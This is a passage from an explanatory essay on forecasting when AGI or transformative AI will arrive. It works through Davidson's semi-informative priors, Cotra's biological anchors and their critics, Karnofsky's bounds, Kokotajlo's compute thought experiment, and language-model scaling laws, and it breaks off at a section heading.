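Davidson calls the results "semi-informative priors" because the forecaster uses a little outside knowledge to choose N. A prior is a probability held before considering some body of evidence. Davidson draws the outside knowledge from comparisons with other projects, all of which he considers weak. He most trusts the comparison with 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to develop, which had a median completion time of 75 years. This list implies 1/50 at face value and 1/300 after allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also puts the figure below 1/130 based on how rarely technologies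 have transformed work and society. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year, although he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Other choices matter less. The 4.2% estimate falls to 3.6% if it responds twice as strongly to failures, and rises to 4.8% if the count starts in 2000 instead of 1956.

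### Counting trials in research and compute

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since AI had far more researchers in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He gets this from a standard economic model. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years so far. The model is

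dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, adding up the progress over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). A 1% increase in R then always raises A by the same percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in research does too.

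The number of AI papers had been growing about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole. On these figures, AI completes about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. To set a first-trial probability for it, he compares compute with research. In one well-studied image-recognition task, better algorithms had cut the compute needed 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to five and a half doublings of compute, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. Treating one doubling of research as worth about five of compute gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036. Three other methods, which use estimates of the computation done by brains and evolution, give 12%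 to 22%. His average over all four is 15%.

The highest of these results comes from a log-uniform distribution between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Each order of magnitude gets a 5% probability, or 4% after he sets aside a 20% chance that the requirement exceeds 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
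| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined central case starts with 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson then shifts weight away from the versions that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2020. This method gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

### Which quantity to spread evenly

Ignorance about the required compute, D, doesn't determine the scale on which a forecaster should spread probability evenly. In the earlier example, the range extends to 10³⁶ FLOP and amounts up to 10²⁹ have failed. Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude gives the next factor of ten a 14% chance of containing the requirement. Spreading it evenly over FLOP gives about one chance in a million, because nearly all the numbers below 10³⁶ are close to 10³⁶. A forecaster who claims to know nothing about D could also claim to know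 nothing about 1/D, the share of the job that one FLOP does, and spreading probability evenly over 1/D gives a 90% chance.

A good reason to use a logarithmic scale here is that a distribution that is flat in log D is also flat in the logarithm of any other power of D, including 1/D. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how many parameters a model needs, and training data grows in proportion to parameters. Compute is then proportional to the square of the number of parameters, so a log-uniform distribution for either quantity implies one for the other.

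This defence doesn't help us choose between compute and time. A flat distribution over the logarithm of compute is flat over years only while compute grows at a steady exponential rate. If growth stopped, the chance of AGI arriving in later years would drop to zero in a model based purely on compute, but would still be above zero in one based on calendar years. Similarly, Davidson's central estimates differ almost fourfold because research and compute had been growing unusually fast. He averages them, which is reasonable, but the right weights depend on what drives progress in AI.

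The shape of the distribution can matter more than its scale. Davidson considers someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. His own distributions, which have long tails like the Pareto, put the median below 10²³, while a log-uniform distribution that fits the same two beliefs puts it at about 10³¹. He recommends the log-uniform distribution for people who have a believable upper end, and his own for people who don't.

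### The choice of comparisons

Davidson's result depends most on the first-trial probability, which he based on comparisons he picked himself. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes these comparisons as among the most important parts of the framework and says that other choices would make a very big difference. Reviewers of the report suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would presumably lower the estimate. Some of the data may also be out of date. AI has recently settled hundreds of mathematical problems in a single release, so a resolution rate of 1/170 a year is probably no longer accurate even for mathematics.

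Davidson accepts that the inputs are highly subjective, but his model still shows what a sceptic has to believe. For the probability of AGI by 2036 to be as low as 0.5%, the first-trial probability must be about 1/3,000, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take some 3,000 years. The failures since then can't justify such a low figure. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Even counting from 5000 BC, with each year weighted by world population, lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 2.9%. So the failure to build AGI since the 1950s is a poor argument that it is still far away, though a better one against someone who thought it would be easy.

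The single figure of 8% also doesn't show how little evidence supports it. An insurer might give an 8% chance of a claim after studying thousands of similar customers, and new evidence would hardly change that estimate. Davidson's 8% could change a lot with new evidence, so his range of 1% to 18% is a better guide to what the method can establish.

### A problem that may have no solution

Both the simple log-uniform model and the Pareto model assume that enough resources will eventually solve the problem. A forecaster can drop this assumption by assigning some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute will be enough.

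In the example from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, suppose there is a 20% chance that no amount of compute is enough. Each order of magnitude then starts with 8% instead of 10%. After failure up to 10²⁹ FLOP, 76% of the original probability remains, so the next order of magnitude has a chance of 8/76, or 10.5%, instead of 14%. The chance that no amount is enough rises from 20% to 26%. After failure up to 10³⁵ FLOP, the last order of magnitude has a 29% chance instead of the false certainty of 100%.

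Davidson finds a similarly modest effect in his calendar-year model, where a 20% starting chance that AGI is impossible lowers his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The effect is much larger for people who expected early success. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance of impossibility from 20% to 67%.

Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, which is a good reason to assign only a small probability to transformative AI being impossible with any amount of compute. They are weaker evidence that current training methods will work at some affordable scale, so a forecaster who applies the model only to those methods should assign a higher probability to their not working.

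### Evidence that the models leave out

Everyone knows more than the person in Davidson's thought experiment. Cotton-Barratt notes that we may not know how hard fusion is, but we can be almost certain that spending another $100 on it won't solve it today. Likewise, a forecaster who can see that AI systems still lack important abilities should give AGI in the next few months a lower probability than the formula implies.

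Knowing which parts of a problem remain can change a forecast greatly. Davidson modeled AGI as requiring several independent achievements. If the forecaster doesn't know how many of them are finished, and keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same, the estimate for 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. But if the forecaster knows that three independent achievements each remain unfinished after 64 years of work, even Laplace's generous rule gives each of them only a 20% chance by 2036, and all three together less than 1%. It is hard to know that the achievements are independent, because one new method might deliver all three.

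Davidson deliberately left such evidence out and meant his 8% as a starting point. Karnofsky took it into account in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* and put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. These estimates are much higher than a prior of 20% for AGI by 2100, even allowing for the different milestones.

Evidence since 2021 has both raised and lowered the estimate. The lack of AGI so far lowers it, mainly because fewer years remain before 2036. Davidson calculated that his 8.0% estimate would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

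However, compute has grown much faster than he assumed in his cautious case, where the largest training run grew about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Grok 4, released in 2025, already used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, the largest run when he wrote. All the runs in between failed, which in his log-uniform model raises the chance of success in the next order of magnitude only from 4.4% to 5.2%. But developers are getting through each order of magnitude sooner than he assumed, so the chance per year is higher.

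The largest change is in what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson listed scientific research among the things AI was nowhere near doing as well as people, and advised readers to lower their near-term estimates for that reason. Since then, AI models have settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so evidence about AI's abilities now favours earlier dates.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. A chance of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress since 2021 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds become 10 to 21, or a 32% chance. The factor of ten is a judgement, and a factor of 21 would bring the chance to 50%. The result also depends on the prior, since the same tenfold evidence raises a prior of 1% to 9% and a prior of 18% to 69%.

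## Brains and evolution as bounds on the compute required

In the log-uniform model, the forecast depends mostly on the upper end of the range, so forecasters need a reason for the value they choose. They have looked for one in biology. The computation a human brain performs might suggest the least that a machine needs for human-level intelligence. Evolution produced that brain from very simple nervous systems, so the computation in all the animal brains along the way might suggest the most.

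Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated both figures and several in between. She asked how much compute it would take to train one transformative model with 2020 methods, if researchers had two to five years to design it. By "transformative" she meant a model that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She treated later algorithmic progress separately.

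### Six estimates from biology

Drawing on a report by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Sandberg's 10¹⁶. A person takes roughly 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to peak productivity. The brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and this total is called the lifetime anchor. Cotra multiplies it by about 1,000, mainly because AI models need far more practice than people do. For example, GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

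For the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra starts with the 600 million years since animals first had neurons, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals in that time were tiny, so she takes a nematode worm as the typical ancestor. She assumes that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment and that each performed 10⁴ FLOP a second, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP a second. Over the whole period this comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

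The other four anchors assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second while it runs. This is ten times the figure for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than nature's. Cotra then estimates the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples it must learn from. H is the "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measures H in subjective seconds, the time a person would take to process the same data.

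For a model with long training tasks, F is 10¹⁶, H is about a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds) and P is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in one of her worked examples, which gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples here. Multiplying F, H and the number of training examples gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Her median is about 10³⁸ because she combines whole probability distributions instead of central values.

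The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution selected among genomes rather than among all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra therefore sets the parameter count P at 7.5 × 10⁸ and keeps the long training tasks.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation of a brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
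| Neural network, short tasks | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
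| None of these | More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

The figure for the lifetime anchor includes a correction. The median was originally 10²⁷ FLOP, and a substantial part of the distribution lay below the compute developers had already used. Cotra thought that if that little compute were enough, some company would have already trained a transformative model, or at least made a great deal of money from a less capable one. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-task distribution, and very little of the others.

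The weighted mixture has a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, it gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she expected other people to choose different ones.

### How long the training tasks must be

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and differ only in the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but a model learning to run a research project might have to finish the project first. Each round of feedback then requires all the computation the model performs during the project.

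Cotra argues that the horizon could be long because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods are far less efficient, so researchers might have to train a model to be good at learning. Evolution did something similar, and selection between learners could happen only after they had lived long enough to reproduce. The naive guess for the horizon is therefore the length of a generation, which is months or years.

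There are several ways around this. Human teachers can reward steps that tend to work out well, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can divide a long task into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones, just as the rules of addition learned on short numbers apply to longer ones.

Most real training would mix tasks of many lengths, and in Cotra's simple model of such a mixture, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Task lengths in the model range from one second to a billion seconds, increasing by factors of ten. A fraction q of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Nobody had measured q, and the compute required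 differs by a factor of about 150,000 between these two values.

AI progress since 2020 is evidence against the longest horizons. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word and then train them on longer problems, yet GPT-5 completed about half of the tasks that take an expert a little over two hours. Its training did not require years of experience per example. But a two-hour programming task is much shorter than a research project, so the evidence doesn't show which horizon a transformative model needs.

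The genome anchor also fails a test that Cotra set for it. She estimated the cost of training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new video games as quickly as people do. The ordinary neural network formula gave about $200 million, which explained why nobody had done it. If only the genome's worth of parameters mattered, the cost would have been two or three million dollars, yet several groups had already tried to train models that learn quickly, and none had matched human speed. She kept the genome anchor partly as a rough guide to how much of the training might need long tasks.

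### Why a brain doesn't set a minimum

A brain is only one example of a working system, so it can't set a strict lower bound on the compute required. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives reasons to think a machine could match it with fewer operations. Neurons usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in half a second must take fewer than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. A fast chip can simulate many slow processors by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. Neurons are also noisy, and it takes many of them to do exact arithmetic. Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation, and he sees no reason to expect its software to be any closer to perfect.

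These arguments show that the minimum compute required is very probably less than the brain uses, but not that anyone knows how to reach it. Evidence from animals is mixed too. In a summary of Cotra's report for Cold Takes, Karnofsky mentions that Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, compared AI with honeybees. AI systems could apparently do the most impressive things Costa found bees doing, with about a thousandth of the computation. However, Costa used separate AI systems for the comparison, while a bee does many different things with one brain.

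The lifetime figure is even less secure as a minimum for training. It may be too high, since engineers might find a better learning method than the brain's. But evolution has already given babies brains that learn language easily and expect the world to contain objects and faces, so the figure may instead be too low. To reach adult ability with only 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to build in something equivalent.

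A lifetime of brain computation is not enough by itself to produce transformative AI, since Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure without doing so. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 3-fold a year since 2020, the low end of the published central estimates, the run was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's units, which is also above the median of her adjusted lifetime anchor. If efficiency has improved 10-fold a year, the run was worth about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is above her median for short tasks. These comparisons count against the lower anchors, but how strongly depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

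### Why evolution might set a maximum

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, and it required no understanding of intelligence. If AI researchers can search for good designs at least as efficiently as natural selection, 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough.

Cotra thinks researchers could produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. AI has already learned to recognise objects and control movement, two abilities that natural selection favoured strongly, with vastly less computation than evolution needed. At the rate of computation she estimates for evolution, AlphaStar's whole training run amounts to less than one second. She also thinks a deliberate search could avoid much of evolution's waste. The number of worms alive at any time depended on the food supply, not on how many a search for intelligence required. Animals often lived or died by luck,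 whereas a designed test could reward the right behaviour more reliably.

On this basis, Cotra gives about a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, which makes it an uncertain upper bound. She could understand someone putting the chance of needing more at 25% instead of 10%, but not at 50%. She gives about an 80% chance that the compute in the long-task anchor, or less, would be enough, and could understand someone going as low as one in three.

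In Scott Alexander's article *Bio Anchors*, even Yudkowsky reluctantly places the right anchor for training somewhere between a human childhood and evolution, which are 17 orders of magnitude apart. At the two growth rates from the first section, effective compute would grow by that much in 17 years (at 10.7-fold a year) or 31 years (at 3.6-fold), if either rate could last. Yudkowsky objects that the evolution figure is too large to be informative. He expects somebody to find a method that needs much less compute, so a date based on the compute needed to rerun evolution could be decades too late.

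### Karnofsky's bounds on the date

Many readers took Cotra's median date of about 2050 as a prediction. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues for a different use. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the enormous trial-and-error training that the report models. He expects AI systems to spread through the economy first and bring in money, data and researchers, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. His argument has five premises:

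1. Some method that people can already describe would produce transformative AI at a large enough scale.
2. The scale is probably no larger than the long-task anchor, and more probably no larger than the evolution anchor.
3. Developers will be able to afford the long-task anchor by about 2060 and the evolution anchor by about 2100.
4. By then researchers will also have had decades, and strong incentives, to deal with obstacles other than compute.
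5. If a cheaper method exists, somebody may find it first, which would only make the date earlier.

He concludes that it would be mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and significantly surprising if it had not arrived by 2100. He would normally translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers this to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof.

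The five premises limit only how late the date is likely to be. Karnofsky had separate reasons to doubt an early date. If long training tasks matter, developers would probably not have enough compute by 2036. Even with enough compute, he thought fifteen years might be too short to collect the data and build the training environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect an entirely new approach that soon.

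| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could find reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

These bounds are very loose. Forecasts of 25% and 75% for 2060 both fall within them, although people who held those two forecasts would probably plan quite differently. Karnofsky wanted the bounds only to decide whether to take seriously the idea that transformative AI could arrive this century, and even the low end of each range is enough for that.

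The third premise depends on the price of computing. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual output. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, falling by a factor of a million, and that better methods would reduce the evolution requirement to 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100. Together these assumptions reduce the cost to about $10 trillion.

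*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, and gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic. If prices halve every 3.5 years, they fall about 20,000-fold in 50 years and the same training run costs $500 trillion. More recently, AI chips have improved fast enough to halve the price of computing every 1.7 years, which is more favorable to Cotra's forecast. But this trend covers only a few years, partly reflects one-off gains from designing chips specially for AI, and is weak evidence about prices in the 2060s.

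### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) thought that the most important disagreement about the report was over the middle of Cotra's distribution. He imagined that every computer magically became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and everything else improved to match. A developer who trained a model with 10²³ FLOP in the real world would have 10³⁵ in this scenario. He asked whether somebody would then build transformative AI by the end of 2020.

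He suggested five projects, each of which uses ideas people already had:

- A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain trains on all 30,000 games in an online store, for about 10³⁴ FLOP. It also learns to predict text, images and video, and to talk with billions of people.
- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters trains on the world's text, audio and video, also for about 10³⁴ FLOP. Many copies then work together, with each handing parts of a task to others, and the developer keeps the teams that do best.
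- A simulated world evolves intelligent creatures. Since 10³⁵ FLOP is a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution, the simulation has to be a million times more efficient.
- Engineers design machines by testing huge numbers of variations in very detailed simulations.
- Researchers scan a brain, fill in the missing details at random and run the result for a simulated year, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. They then try ten billion variations.

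Kokotajlo put the chance that at least something of this kind would work at 90%, and would have said 99% on his own reasoning alone. Cotra's median of about 10³⁵ corresponds to a 50% chance. He estimates that someone who puts the chance at 80% but otherwise accepts her model should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

The thought experiment is easier to grasp than a bare figure like 10³⁵, which means nothing to most people. It also leaves doubters to explain why each project would fail. But describing an enormous project doesn't show that it would work. One reviewer complained that the engineering project amounts to saying that more compute would be useful for simulations, without saying what the simulations would achieve.

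Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered the brain project for a much smaller animal, the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or $3 of computing. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that the project didn't have to copy any particular brain, and that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify what each neuron does. Shah answered that even if worms were 100 times harder, the cost would still be only $300. He expected the project to fail because researchers would have to guess too many details that a scan leaves out, such as how neurons change during learning. More compute doesn't help much if the number of possible guesses grows faster than the budget.

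Kokotajlo later listed ways in which 12 more orders of magnitude of compute might not be enough. The first was that language models might stop improving steadily with scale, which he gave about a 20% chance of happening within six orders of magnitude. If that happened, the language model project would probably fail, and perhaps the game-playing one too, so the five projects' chances of success are not independent.

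In reply to *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, he also explained that he wasn't assuming developers would get 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon. The thought experiment is only about how much compute transformative AI would require. Effective compute would take about 12 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude if it grew 10.7-fold a year, and about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year.

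### Methods that might never get there

Karnofsky's first premise is that some describable method would work at a large enough scale. Yudkowsky thought this was probably false of the method Cotra had studied most. He expected that if developers scaled GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain and trained it with the methods of the time, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level expected of GPT-4. In that case the neural network anchors would be estimates of the compute for a method that doesn't work, and they would put no upper limit on the compute required.

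Karnofsky answered that GPT-3's exact design might well fail, but that something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. He also thought Yudkowsky spent most of his essay on other points and hardly argued for this one.

Events since then have favoured Karnofsky. Models descended from GPT-3 have far surpassed GPT-4. Developers made many additions to the method, most importantly practice on hard problems that taught models to reason, so Yudkowsky's prediction about the unmodified method remains largely untested. But Karnofsky's argument requires only a method that researchers could develop from the existing one. The success of such methods so far makes it more likely that they can lead to transformative AI, but whether they can is still unknown.

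The evolution anchor is less exposed to this objection, since it doesn't depend on neural networks continuing to improve. If human reasoning includes something that current methods can't learn, natural selection must have produced it, and a good enough rerun of evolution should be able to produce it again. That is why Karnofsky calls the evolution anchor very conservative. A critic has to dispute that a rerun would succeed with the stated amount of compute.

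### Luck and the cost of a world

Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. If evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a million, people on that planet would see a single success and underestimate how many attempts it usually takes. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a correction for this by Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI trends, of up to six orders of magnitude, which raises the top of the range from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

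Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined the same problem in a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* They replied in part by pointing to abilities that evolved more than once. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated when animals had at most very simple nervous systems, and both lines later produced animals that solve problems and learn from experience. Crows also evolved their intelligence separately from apes. If these steps had needed extraordinary luck, they would be unlikely to have happened several times on one planet.

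This reply covers most of the 600 million years in Cotra's estimate, but it can't show that simple nervous systems were easy to evolve, because octopuses and humans may have inherited theirs from the same ancestor. It also doesn't cover the last step, from apes to people, which happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the size of the correction depends on how to reason from one's own existence, an unresolved question in probability theory. On one view, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce more observers. On another view it isn't, so intelligence may still have evolved by luck.

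Luck in the last step, from apes to humans, might add less compute than it seems to. Suppose that 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time during the six million years since they separated from chimpanzees, and that each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Their brains would have performed about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP in total. A simulation could save its state at the separation and repeat only the part that followed. A million repetitions would take 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is less than Cotra's original total. A million-to-one step at the very beginning, among animals with almost no neurons, could also take little compute to repeat. The full correction for luck applies only if the whole history has to run again each time.

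Cotra's figure also leaves out everything that happened outside brains. A rerun of evolution would have to simulate enough of the animals' bodies and surroundings, including weather, food and other animals, for intelligence to be useful. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* includes the compute needed to simulate the environment among its criticisms. Cotra expects environments to take much less compute than the models that learn in them, as is true of most computer games. This is less obviously true for worms, because their entire nervous system is estimated to take only 10⁴ FLOP per second, and even a crude simulation of the soil around each worm could take more. Cotra acknowledges that simulating the DNA of such small animals might also take more compute than simulating their neurons. She thought a designed search would need less compute than evolution, but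 she left her estimate at 10⁴¹ FLOP partly to make up for omissions like these.

Kokotajlo answers that nobody would copy the natural world. A developer could build one that rewards intelligence much more directly, for instance with machines that feed any creature that solves a puzzle. People likewise bred dogs from wolves far faster than natural selection would have changed them. This is a reasonable hope, but the evolution bound was attractive because evolution is known to have worked. A redesigned version that needs less compute is a new method, and nobody has shown that it would work.

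### Data and training tasks

Cotra's anchors estimate the compute required if developers also have the necessary data and training environments. If a model must practise running companies for a year at a time, for example, the developer needs a huge number of realistic companies for it to run, as well as the compute for each attempt. Karnofsky agrees that setting up this kind of practice could be prohibitively difficult, and that Cotra's report treats compute as the only major obstacle when it probably isn't.

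His reply relies on incentives and time. Once computing is plentiful, anyone who removes the remaining obstacle stands to make a fortune, and on Cotra's projections researchers would have several decades to do it. The growth in AI spending since 2021 supports the argument about incentives, but the argument about time has become weaker because effective compute has been growing much faster than Cotra expected. Developers may reach a given anchor years earlier, with less time to collect the data and build the environments. A forecaster who moves Karnofsky's dates earlier to match the growth in compute should check whether this other work can speed up as well. It may, since AI systems now write much of the software that such environments require, but the anchors don't include an estimate of that speedup.

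Extra compute might also be unable to speed up some of the work, if the only way to learn whether a drug or a company succeeds is to wait. In that case the developer needs a good substitute for the real outcome, such as an expert's judgement of whether a plan is promising, and the quality of that substitute limits how good the model can be.

### What each position requires

A forecaster who believes that transformative AI needs much more than 10⁴¹ FLOP has to think that researchers will remain worse at designing minds than natural selection was, that evolution had enormous luck that can't be repeated without far more compute, or that simulating the environment takes far more compute than simulating the animals. Each is possible, but the first is hard to reconcile with how much less compute AI has needed than evolution did for vision, language and mathematics.

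A forecaster who believes that much less than 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough has to accept that developers have used hundreds of times more and still not built transformative AI. They may lack an important idea, as McCarthy thought in the 1980s, but then the growth of compute is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. A forecaster who treats the brain's computation as a firm minimum has to believe that engineers can't improve on the brain. The only evidence for this is that they haven't yet done so across the whole range of human abilities.

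Even if the evolution figure is an upper bound on the compute required, it can limit the date of transformative AI only if better methods first reduce that requirement by many orders of magnitude. The figure is about 14 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training run. At its recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, physical compute would take another 20 years to grow that much. If training costs also kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the final run would cost more than 100 billion times as much as Grok 4's, which nobody could pay.

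## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Cotra considered extrapolating the performance of existing AI models, a more direct method than biological anchors. According to *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, she set it aside because it was unclear which measure of performance to use. The measure with the most regular trend is a language model's error in predicting text.

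### How prediction error falls with compute

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The basic scaling law for compute is

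L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss.

Many forecasters use the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla. It has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

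L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, and the reducible loss is the amount above it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.15). Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

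Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss to 1.91. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token (a geometric mean) rises from 13.5% to 14.8%, and even unlimited compute would raise it only to 18.3%. Halving the gap between the loss and the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because different experiments can give different slopes. Small errors in procedure can also distort the fits. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of Hoffmann's fits and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published formula. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, but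 Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. Chinchilla's practical advice on dividing a compute budget between parameters and data still held when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested it against various errors.

### Why a lower loss doesn't identify a skill

Loss is an average over all the text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at names and common phrases without getting better at proofs.

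In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and by their scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.36. They then measured how closely each model's predictions followed solutions written by stronger AI models, and combined several such measures into one ranking. The average correlation between this ranking and the test rankings was 0.81. The models' predictions therefore contained much information about their skills that was mostly averaged away in the loss on web text. But choosing the right combination of measures required scores on other tests, so a forecaster can't use the method for abilities that no model has yet shown.

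Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

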